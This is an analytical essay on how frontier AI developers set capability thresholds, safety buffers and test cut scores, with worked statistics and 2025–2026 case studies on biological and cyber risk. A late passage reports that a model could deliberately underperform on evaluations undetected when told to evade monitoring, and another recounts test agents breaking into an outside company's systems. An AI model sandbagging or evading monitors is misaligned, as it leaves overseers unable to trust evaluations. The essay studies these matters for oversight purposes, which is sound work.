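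A member of the research group GovAI welcomes the new levels in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* but finds them vague. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the tracked and critical levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe". Google doesn't explain the difference in practice, so outsiders can't tell how much earlier the tracked level would take effect than the critical one. Google also defines alert thresholds only for critical levels, so a tracked level has no stated buffer of its own.

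### Why effective compute tracks capability less well now

To measure effective compute, a developer compares a model's performance with the trend for models trained by an older method. A K-fold increase means that the model has improved as much as the older model would have with K times the training computation. In 2023 Anthropic suggested measuring performance by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. By 2025 it planned to use a weighted mix of datasets in areas related to its thresholds, such as coding and science.

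Anthropic takes this measurement on the pretrained model, before the later training that turns it into a useful assistant or agent. It tracks improvements from that later training in calendar months because it has no metric for them. Anthropic roughly estimates that from 2018 to 2024, computation grew 4.2x a year, while better algorithms contributed another 2.8x and post-training another 3x, which multiply to about 35x a year. On a logarithmic scale, post-training accounted for almost a third of that growth.

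Capability can also grow without any training. The UK AI Security Institute found with hacking challenges that a user who pays for more tokens can get a more capable system at the same effective compute. Better scaffolds have a similar effect. A developer that waits for a 4x increase in effective compute before retesting could miss all these gains, so the calendar limit is the main protection.

At 35x a year, the old 6x buffer would have covered about six months of progress, and the 1.5x left over after a 4x interval would have covered about six weeks. After Anthropic lengthened the calendar interval, total progress between two tests could use up nearly all of the old buffer. The compute trigger wouldn't bring the test forward, because growth in pretraining alone, at about 12x a year, would take almost seven months to reach 4x.

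These are averages over several years, and the post-training figure is an informal guess. Compute can grow much faster within a single training run. If the run uses compute at a steady rate, the last fourfold increase in the total takes up three quarters of the run, which could be only weeks. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore required tests during training as well as after it.

### Working out a buffer from the rate of growth

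A developer can instead calculate the buffer from the time it needs. Suppose capability doubles every d days, and let t be the number of days until the next test plus the number of days to install safeguards. A model with capability c today will have capability c × 2^(t/d) when the safeguards are ready. To keep that figure at or below the threshold T, the developer has to raise the alarm at

alarm level = T / 2^(t/d)

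METR's task-length measure suits this formula because METR also estimates how long it takes to double. Its estimate was 207 days in 2025 and 89 days in January 2026. The table shows the divisor for both estimates and for a value between them.

| Time needed (t) | Doubling in 207 days | Doubling in 4 months | Doubling in 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 days | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 182 days | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
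| 273 days | 2.5 | 4.7 | 8.4 |
| 365 days | 3.4 | 8.0 | 17 |

For example, suppose a developer sets its threshold at tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. If it tests every three months and needs another three to install safeguards, t is 182 days. It should set its alarm at about 22 hours for the slowest growth rate, 14 hours for the middle rate and 10 hours for the fastest. METR considers its own estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and the 22-hour alarm falls in that range.

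These divisors apply to task length, so they can't be compared directly with a 6x buffer in effective compute. If effective compute grew 35x a year, as Anthropic estimated, it doubled about every 71 days, faster than task length did at any of the rates in the table.

The time the buffer must cover depends on what the developer does after an alarm. If the developer has built the safeguards in advance, or stops training and withholds the model until they are ready, the buffer only has to cover the time to the next test. Cutting t from 182 days to 91 lowers the divisor from 4.1 to 2.0 at the fastest rate, so preparing safeguards early can shrink the buffer as much as halving the interval between tests.

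Since a miss does more harm than a false alarm, a developer that is unsure of the doubling time should plan for the shorter end of the plausible range. If it plans for 207 days and the real figure is 89, a model just below the alarm would cross the threshold after 78 days and go without adequate safeguards for the remaining 104.

The formula also assumes that the dangerous ability grows smoothly and at the same rate as performance on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. The ability to help with laboratory work could grow faster or slower. Ability can also jump from one model to the next, so the buffer should be at least as large as the biggest jump the developer expects between one tested model and the next.

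### What the buffer does to the test

A buffer makes testing harder, because the test must separate the safe model from one that is also somewhat below the threshold. In the running example, a model at the threshold solves 50% of the items and the safe model solves 30%. Suppose each doubling of task length raises ability by 0.4 units. This rate is invented, as are the two success rates. The table shows how many items the evaluator needs to allow for 182 days of growth, with a miss rate of 0.1% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

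| Doubling time | Share of items solved today by a model that will reach the threshold in 182 days | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 50% | 114 |
| 207 days | 41% | about 350 |
| 4 months | 35% | about 1,425 |
| 89 days | 31% | more than 100,000 |

At the fastest rate, even the safe model would reach the threshold in 189 days, a week after the period ends. No practical test can distinguish it from a model that would reach it in 182 days, and a developer has little reason to want such a test, since both models will soon need the same safeguards.

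More frequent testing solves much of this problem. If the safeguards are ready and capability doubles every 89 days, testing every 91 days takes about 450 items per test, or 900 in half a year. Testing every six or seven weeks takes about 200 items per test, or roughly 800 in half a year. But every test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the safe model never improved, four independent tests would have a 34% chance of flagging it at least once, compared with 19% for two. The evaluator also needs fresh items for each round.

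### How testing effort affects the delay

A model can also cross the threshold some time before the tests reveal it. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) describe this delay mathematically. They place danger on a single scale, y, and rank tests by severity, meaning the level of danger each can detect. The test sensitivity function, r(y), describes how well the tests cover each level. The evaluator's estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test has detected.

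In this model, a test for a level beyond the AI system's real ability always fails. The estimate can therefore be too low but never too high. If the threshold is y* and the system has reached a higher level y_t, the probability that the tests have revealed the crossing is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y_t

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the probability of detection becomes 1 − e^(−kx), where x is the distance past the threshold. On average, the system is 1/k past the threshold when the tests detect the crossing, so doubling the sensitivity halves the delay. Suppose one unit of danger is one doubling of capability, k is 2 and capability doubles every 89 days. The average delay is then about 45 days, and the crossing has a 5% chance of still being undetected after 133 days.

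Without a buffer, the probability of detection is zero at the moment the system crosses the threshold. A buffer allows tests to trigger the alarm earlier. If the evaluator sets the alarm a distance b below the threshold, the probability that it has gone off by the time the system crosses is 1 − e^(−kb). Limiting misses to 5% requires a buffer of about 3/k, and limiting them to 0.1% requires about 6.9/k. If k is 2, these buffers are 1.5 and 3.5 doublings, not counting the time needed to install safeguards. Weaker tests have a lower k, so a developer who relies on them needs a larger buffer than one with good tests, even if their models improve at the same rate.

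The delay in detecting a crossing also depends on which tests the evaluator invests in. Suppose its tests cover every level up to the threshold but none for two doublings above it. Without a buffer, the evaluator could not detect a crossing until the system had passed through that gap, which takes 178 days at the fastest rate. Adding more of the easier tests would not shorten the delay. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current estimated frontier, which track progress, and more severe tests, which limit the delay.

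They also find that uncertainty about the pace of AI progress and competition between developers both make detection worse. Competition can prevent a developer from building enough tests or acting on a good estimate.

These results are theoretical, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the sensitivity of real tests is usually difficult. The tests in their model never raise a false alarm about a level the system hasn't reached, so the model can show how a buffer reduces misses but not how it affects false alarms.

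### Combining the margins

An evaluator has three reasons to set the alarm below the danger threshold: the test score may be low by chance, the test may not have drawn out the model's full capability, and that capability may grow before the next opportunity to act. Adding a worst-case margin for each would make the buffer larger than it needs to be.

The right way to combine them depends on whether an error is systematic or random. A systematic error pushes every result in the same direction, so the expected sizes of systematic errors add up. Independent random errors combine in squares, like the test and panel errors earlier:

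alarm = threshold − sum of systematic shifts − z × √(sum of squared random errors)

Here z is 3.09 for a miss rate of 0.1%. The table applies this to the 114-item test, with the earlier 10-point elicitation gap and 182 days of growth at the slowest rate. The 2-point error in the growth estimate is an assumption.

| Source | Expected effect on the score | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|
| Luck on 114 items | None | 4.4 points |
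| Elicitation gap | 50% falls to 40% | 1.6 points |
| Growth in 182 days | 40% falls to 32% | 2 points |

A model that will reach the threshold in 182 days would therefore average 32% on this test. The random errors combine to 5.1 points, which puts the alarm at about 16%. Simply adding the three random errors would give 8 points and an alarm at 7%.

Neither alarm is very useful with so few items. If the same elicitation gap affects the safe model, it solves 22% of the items, so an alarm at 16% flags it about 94% of the time and an alarm at 7% flags it almost always. Lowering its false alarm rate to 10% would take about 2,000 items. If the typical error in the growth estimate were 3 points instead of 2, no number of items would be enough, and the evaluator would have to shorten the time between tests or estimate growth more accurately.

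Combining errors by adding their squares is valid only if the errors are independent. If a new prompting technique gets more out of today's model and also speeds up future progress, the errors in the gap and growth estimates will rise together, and the true combined error will be larger than the formula gives.

The evaluator also has to avoid counting the same improvement twice. METR's doubling times already reflect better post-training, because METR tests models that have already been post-trained. The elicitation margin should therefore cover only the capabilities outsiders could draw out of the model today, and the growth margin should cover later improvements.

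### Buffers on top of buffers

Critics of large buffers object that each cautious person adds a margin, until the alarm goes off for every model. Suppose one group defines the threshold, another writes the tests and a third sets the cut score, and each allows for one doubling of capability without telling the others. The alarm then goes off at an eighth of the dangerous level, which is about nine months early if capability doubles every 89 days and 20 months early if it doubles every 207.

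Anthropic's early policy had several such layers. In 2023, the company counted a model as over the threshold if extra post-training costing less than 1% of the model's total training cost would make it dangerous. Anthropic aimed to trigger its tests 6x below that point. In 2024, it began to distinguish "red line" capabilities, which its existing safeguards could not handle, from "yellow line" tests, which were easier to run. Any model that could reach a red line should also pass the yellow-line test. A yellow-line test could leave out a step that was awkward to repeat, such as registering a misspelled web domain.

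The yellow lines led to a dispute over how much caution was enough. When Anthropic evaluated its Claude 3 models, its teams informally estimated the chances that a model would pass the yellow lines after three more months of better elicitation, without further pretraining. The estimates were 30% for autonomous replication, 30% for at least one of the lines for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5% for cyberattack. If these outcomes were independent, the model would be more likely than not to pass at least one line. A critic asked how high the probability had to be before Anthropic would act as if the model had already crossed the line.

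An Anthropic employee replied that the yellow lines were already a buffer before the red lines, which were a 6x buffer before real danger. Crossing a yellow line would require the company to pause until it had safeguards or better tests. Pausing because of a forecast would only bring that disruption forward, taking away time the company could have used to prepare. The employee also warned that tying a pause to the forecasts would distort them, presumably because the forecasters would know a high number could stop the company's work. The 30% also partly reflected uncertainty about which yellow lines the company would use in the next round.

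The reply was reasonable under the rules of the time. Anthropic had promised to retest every three months, so it would probably discover that a model had crossed the threshold soon after it happened, with the 6x buffer still in reserve. Treating a 30% forecast as a crossing would have allowed for the same three months of growth twice. But the argument depended on both rules, and later that year Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer and extended the interval to six months. A 30% chance of crossing the threshold within three months is much more worrying if the next scheduled test is six months away and nobody has stated how far the threshold is from real danger.

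A developer can also reduce the burden of an early alarm by treating it like a first screen, as a reason only for closer testing and preparation. Google's alert threshold works roughly this way. When a model reaches it, Google assesses the model more closely and makes a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If Google finds that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead be to update the alert threshold.

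That flexibility prevents one overcautious test from imposing safeguards indefinitely, but a developer that raises the alert threshold after every alarm no longer has a buffer. Anthropic's 2023 policy made this harder. If the company didn't have the safeguards ready, it had to pause training and, before resuming, confirm that the model was not close to being dangerous, write new tests and update the published policy.

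New evidence about how fast capability is growing can justify moving the alarm. If new measurements showed that capability was doubling every 207 days instead of every 89, a developer that needs 182 days of warning could raise its alarm level by a factor of 2.2. The developer can't tell how fast capability is growing just because a model has set off the alarm. It also needs to know how capable the model's predecessors were and when it tested them.

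## Deciding when the hazard can be neither shown nor ruled out

Some test scores neither show that a model is dangerous nor rule it out. On the 63-item version of the running example, a developer that accepts a miss rate of about 0.1% clears only models that solve 19 items or fewer. If it is equally strict about false alarms, it declares a model dangerous only at a score of 31 or more, which a safe model reaches about 0.1% of the time. Scores from 20 to 30 meet neither standard.

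The safe model has about a 43% chance of scoring in that range, and the model at the threshold has about a 40% chance. Outsiders who learn only that the result was unclear therefore learn almost nothing about the model. The exact score would help them far more, because a score of 20 lowers the odds of danger by a factor of about 70 and a score of 30 raises them by nearly as much.

A test of about 220 items would leave almost no unclear scores. But in most cases that developers have published, more items would not have resolved the uncertainty, because the developers doubted whether their tests measured what an attacker would need, and they still had to choose a verdict.

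### Biological weapons in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter of the two sets it had defined in detail, although it was not sure that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), since October 2024 the company had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Before that it had relied on tests chosen in advance, which could overlook new risks or be stricter than the threshold. If staff could not tell which side of a threshold a model was on, they could not make the affirmative case, so the rules favoured caution.

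The ASL-3 safeguards include filters on users' requests and the model's answers, rewards for outsiders who report ways around the filters, and tighter security for the model's weights. Trusted users can get exemptions from the filters. In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it made the standard easier to meet at the time the company needed to meet it.

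Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and work with a user's files, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the rating precautionary. It used almost the same words for GPT-5. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards for ChatGPT agent included refusing requests that might help someone make a bioweapon and sending suspicious ones to expert reviewers.

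If "definitive" evidence means 95% certainty, a developer that waits for it before flagging a model has an L of 1/19 under the 1/(1 + L) rule. It is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss. That is an odd ratio, so OpenAI's exception was more reasonable than waiting for definitive evidence.

The High rating also covered only part of the danger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* notes that someone could misuse the agent to teach novices to work with dangerous biological materials or to make experts more productive. High covers only help to novices, so a model that helped experts a great deal could pass a test built around that rating.

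Later evidence has not settled whether these models were over their thresholds. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a model was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". The company supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous. The 153-person trial by Hong and colleagues was inconclusive too.

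Anthropic adds that these studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A late result can still confirm a precautionary flag on the newest model, because if last year's model gave novices serious help, this year's stronger one very probably does too. But it can seldom justify lifting the flag, since the new model could be over the threshold even if the old one gave little help.

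### Cyberattack in 2026

The doubt about cyberattacks ended much sooner. In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its upcoming models would probably reach High in cybersecurity, partly because they could work longer without human help, as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported. The first model it treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, again as a precaution. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since then. These safeguards combine refusals by the model, automatic filters, and later checks for misuse.

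A High rating does not guarantee that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products will also be running when it tests a model. In an accident in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's retrospective tests suggest that its public safeguards would have prevented this. But under its framework, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risks of a High model only before deployment, whereas for a Critical model it must also do so during development.

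The next case concerned the Critical level. A model reaches it in cybersecurity by meeting either of two conditions:

- it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of preliminary tests and the views of experts. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training and tests, and planned further tests with government agencies and safety organisations.

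OpenAI designated Astra Critical 25 days later. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in its training data. So OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in its attacks. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

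OpenAI could settle the question quickly because testers can run a cyberattack in a sealed environment and see whether it works. A working attack shows the ability directly, and if it exploits a previously unknown flaw, leaked answers or a lucky guess cannot easily explain it. No responsible tester can do the same with a biological weapon. Biosecurity evaluators have to infer the ability from written answers, separate laboratory steps and harmless substitutes, so better tests may reduce their doubt but will probably not remove it.

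Even the decision about Astra involved some judgement, because the first condition requires success against "many" critical systems and OpenAI did not publish how many would be enough. OpenAI described complete attacks on one browser and one operating system. This evidence is still much stronger than the evidence behind the High ratings in biology, because it includes examples of the dangerous act itself.

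A newer decision follows the same pattern. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026, rated it Critical and limited it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity. The model also helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. These results show how much people can do with the model, but they are weaker evidence of what it can do alone, which is what the threshold concerns.

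OpenAI has also extended its protections to the stages before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes sealed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse when outsiders get access. Starting earlier reduces the danger of relying on a rating that triggers safeguards only at deployment.

### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

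Anthropic has a lower threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for new weapons. It concluded in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that the lower threshold had been reached and the higher one had not. It applied protective measures for both kinds of weapon anyway.

Whether the model meets the higher threshold depends heavily on the threshold's wording. In February, Anthropic set it at the ability to "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic revised the threshold on 26 May, two weeks before the system card came out, saying the new version would better track the threat it was concerned about.

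To meet the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model must be able to substitute for scarce human expertise. It must enable a well-resourced team to design and deploy a new weapon when the team would otherwise have needed to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon need only be capable of consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, which is less damage than was required before.

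The change made one part of the threshold harder to reach and another part easier. A model that speeds up a team's work without replacing its missing specialist might count as significant help under the old wording but not under the new one. Anthropic's June system card puts Mythos 5 near this gap, since Anthropic says there that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. The old wording also required a more damaging weapon, so it might not have led to a different verdict. But unless Anthropic publishes its result under both definitions, outsiders cannot tell whether the verdict reflects the model's capabilities or the change in wording.

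The higher threshold now makes less difference to Anthropic's own safeguards than its name suggests. If a model reaches it, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends much stricter safeguards for the whole industry, which would probably include security strong enough to keep well-resourced attackers from stealing the model. Finding that a model has crossed the threshold would therefore matter most to Anthropic's case for action by other companies.

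### What developers use instead of error rates

None of these decisions came with a stated miss rate, false alarm rate or loss ratio. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An evaluator cannot tell from either phrase how many dangerous models the process may clear.

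Some of the thresholds are defined with numbers, but those numbers don't set how sure the developer must be that a model is below the threshold. For example, a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model can also reach it if AI progress becomes twice as fast as the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's illustration, if normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale each year, doubled progress would be equivalent to about an 81-fold increase. An evaluator could measure that increase and still not know whether to flag a model with a 5% chance of causing it.

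Without an error rate, the verdict on an unclear result depends on which side has to make its case:

| Standard | Where a developer has used it | Verdict if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the model is far enough below the threshold | Anthropic, from October 2024 | Flag |
| Flag if the developer cannot rule out the capability | OpenAI's first announcement about Astra | Flag |
| Have definitive evidence of the capability | OpenAI's description of High in biology | Clear, unless the developer makes an exception |
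| Determine that the model has the capability | Anthropic's current threshold for automated research | Clear |

Law alone has not filled the gap. Anthropic describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice as starting to require developers to create and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, but a duty to publish a framework does not itself set a limit on missed hazards. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

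Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an outside audit deserves. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The levels would help readers judge how far to trust the evidence behind a decision. Readers would still need an error rate, because even honest evaluators with full access can use a test that misses dangerous models.

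### The dispute over precautionary flags

One reason to flag a model when the evidence is unclear is that a missed hazard can do far more harm than a false alarm. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, granted that nobody could be sure ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to do severe harm, but said publicly that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Fortune. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, strong safeguards were justified as long as the probability of danger was above about 1%.

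Anthropic's experience adds two practical arguments for flagging a hazard as a precaution. It was able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone, with what it considered a reasonable burden on its operations. The prospect of needing them also led it to develop more accurate filters, which it would have needed later anyway. A precautionary flag can give a developer time to improve its safeguards before they are essential.

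Supporters also point out that developers can relax safeguards later, while nobody can recall stolen weights or undo an attack. So far, though, the developers in these cases have kept or strengthened their safeguards. Anthropic has been improving its ASL-3 protections since May 2025 and now promises to maintain or improve them. OpenAI repeated its precautionary rating for GPT-5. As newer models replace the one in doubt, the developer has little reason to go back and prove that the flag was a false alarm. Estimates of the burden such a flag imposes should therefore cover the years it may last, not only the months until the next study.

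Developers have reduced the harm from false alarms mostly by exempting particular users from restrictions, while keeping those restrictions for the general public. OpenAI offers its advanced cybersecurity abilities to selected testers first and then to a larger group of defenders, and Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters. These exemptions help large, established organisations most, since they can more easily prove who they are.

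Restricting a model can place a considerable burden on people other than its developer. OpenAI warns that Astra's checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the limits will also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses while AI-assisted attacks are increasing. In cybersecurity, restricting a model can therefore lead to successful attacks. A developer that counts only lost sales as the harm from a false alarm will set L too high.

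Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he did not think keeping powerful models "to a chosen few" was a good strategy, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). He has a commercial interest in wide release, but defenders do benefit from access. However, his argument is about how to treat a flagged model, and is not a reason to clear one whose hazard is uncertain.

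Anthropic's own objection is that precautionary flags don't persuade others. It had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would help convince other companies and governments to act, but it found that its internal uncertainty made for "a weak external case". The strict test, with 63 items and a cut of 20, shows why. It also flags 43% of safe models, so a flag multiplies the odds of danger by only about 2.3. From a prior of 10%, a flag raises the probability of danger to about 20%. That is far above the 1% limit at L = 100, so the developer should add safeguards, but a government asked to restrict a whole industry would reasonably object that the model is probably safe.

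Reporting the verdict and the strength of the evidence separately partly solves this problem. On the 63-item test, the developer could apply safeguards at scores of 20 or more but claim to have shown the capability only at 31 or more. This would protect the public at the lower scores without eroding the developer's credibility. OpenAI made a similar distinction in words when it called one rating precautionary and later said that Astra met the Critical threshold.

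Better reporting would not have solved all of Anthropic's difficulties. Anthropic also blames a political climate hostile to regulation and the need for safeguards that no company could build alone. It cites research by RAND, an American policy institute, which found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. If flagging a model triggers a requirement for safeguards that do not exist, the developer must stop, break its policy or avoid flagging the model. In response, Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to separate what it would do alone from what it thinks the industry should do. That made its commitments easier to meet, but it also means that a model can cross a high threshold without Anthropic adopting all the safeguards it recommends.

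### Clearing a model by judgement

When tests cannot settle whether a model is dangerous, a cautious developer may flag it, while a less cautious one may clear it. Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 in biology but cleared Claude Opus 4.6 in automated research, though in both cases it struggled to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 partly substituted for flagging the model as over the threshold. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to identify the main risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A developer that cannot decide whether to flag a model can often provide the protection or analysis that a flag would have required. But a voluntary substitute is easier to drop than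 a requirement, and the public record still lists the model as under the threshold.

Clearing a model can also remove a check on that decision. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic had to obtain a full outside review of a risk report only if the report left out important information and covered "highly capable" models, which the policy defined by the threshold for automated research. If the company wrongly placed a model below that threshold, it would also wrongly conclude that it did not have to show outside reviewers the full report. Anthropic reduced this weakness in April 2026 by allowing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request a review. Requiring a review whenever a result is close to a threshold, whichever side the company puts it on, would be safer still.

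The people who make the final decision are usually also responsible for the company's business. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Even if such people judge honestly, they may lean towards release when the evidence is evenly balanced, for the same reasons that a developer's private loss ratio is lower than society's.

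Decisions to clear newer models could be harder to defend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that when testers instructed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. Other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety rules less often than its predecessor. The finding hardly affects Astra's Critical rating, because a model cannot produce a working attack by underperforming. It matters for the next model that scores just below a threshold, because evaluators could no longer rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal that it had held back.

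### Intermediate warning levels

The way developers define their highest thresholds makes it easier to clear a model than to flag it. A threshold for new biological weapons covers an entire process, from designing an agent to spreading it. Evaluators can argue that a model falls below the threshold by naming just one step it seems unable to do, but to show that it has crossed the threshold they need evidence about nearly every step, and they cannot ethically test the whole process.

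That argument fails if the evaluators are merely unsure whether the model can do the step. Suppose an attack has five steps and they give the model an 80% chance of being able to do each one. If the chances are independent, the model has about a 33% chance of being able to do all five, far above the 1% limit for L = 100. If the abilities tend to occur together, the chance is higher.

One proposal is to keep the highest thresholds and add warning levels between them, each tied to a particular obstacle an attacker would face. The levels would use results that developers can collect, such as how long novices take to finish a laboratory step or how often an expert has to correct them. Knowledge and practical work could have separate levels. As a hypothetical example, if a model halved the time novices needed for one difficult step, the developer might have to extend its filters to questions about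 that step and begin a larger trial.

A developer would commit to each trigger and response before testing. Evidence about one step, which is now easy to dismiss as incomplete, would then be enough to require a response, though a limited one because the evidence is weaker. The developer would have to justify not responding, and outsiders could see how far a model had moved between the two main thresholds.

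Anthropic acknowledges a version of this idea in its policy on automated research, saying that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible if they trigger less demanding safeguards. Google's Tracked Capability Levels already add a lower tier, but their wording for biological weapons is too vague to serve as such a trigger.

Each intermediate level would add another chance of a false alarm, and several small restrictions could together burden users as much as a large one. Trials with novices are slow, so a warning level that depends on them may reflect an older model's abilities. A developer can also choose a lenient trigger, or change it after seeing the results. But with these levels, people would make the judgement earlier, before they know which model it will affect. That makes it harder to adjust the rule to suit a particular release, provided the developer does not apply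 a revised level to a model it has already begun testing.

### What a published decision should state

An outsider should be able to repeat the reasoning from the published evidence to the verdict and see where a different assumption would change the verdict. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit reports cover their scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning. They also recommend stating the assumptions behind findings explicitly, and having findings lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. A capability decision needs the same elements, along with the quantities that determine its error rates.

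Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this. Publishing the test items would spoil them for later models, and details of a biological threat could help an attacker. In those cases an outside reviewer can see the full evidence and publish whether it supports the verdict. Anthropic asks reviewers of its risk reports to state where they disagree, and whether the information it has removed from the public version affects those disagreements. OpenAI says in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will work inside the company to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Having them evaluate the capability verdicts too would be useful, since these determine which safeguards a model needs.

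The developer should also record later changes. OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated change log in Astra's system card. In the 22 September entry, it reports that it updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions, so readers can see that the tests changed after release. A similar log of changes to thresholds and cut scores would have made Anthropic's June verdict easier to judge.

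For the running example, suppose that a model has solved 26 of the 63 items. The developer could publish a decision like this, with the last four entries invented to complete the example:

| What to state | Running example |
|---|---|
| The threshold, and when its wording last changed | A model that solves 50% of the items, unchanged since before testing |
| The result, with the number of independent items | 26 of 63 |
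| The cut scores, set in advance | Safeguards from 20; capability shown from 31 |
| The error rates at the lower cut | Misses 0.1% of models at the threshold; flags 43% of safe models |
| The prior and the loss ratio, with reasons | 10%, and 100 to 1 |
| The probability of danger after the test | About 20%, against a limit of about 1% |
| The verdict, and whether it is precautionary | Flagged as a precaution |
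| How testers drew out the model's ability, and any gap they found | Refusals removed; no gap found on a control model |
| When the decision expires | After 91 days, or sooner if the model gets better tools |
| What evidence would change it | A larger test with a score below its own cut |
| Who decided, and who disagreed | The safety group, with one member in favour of clearing |

With these entries, an outsider can check the verdict without sharing the developer's assumptions. A score of 26 out of 63 multiplies the odds of danger by about 2.3. Someone who thinks the prior should have been 1% would get a probability of about 2.3%, and would still agree with the flag if they thought a miss was 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If they thought it was only ten times as bad, the limit would be 9.1%, and they would conclude that the developer should have cleared the model.
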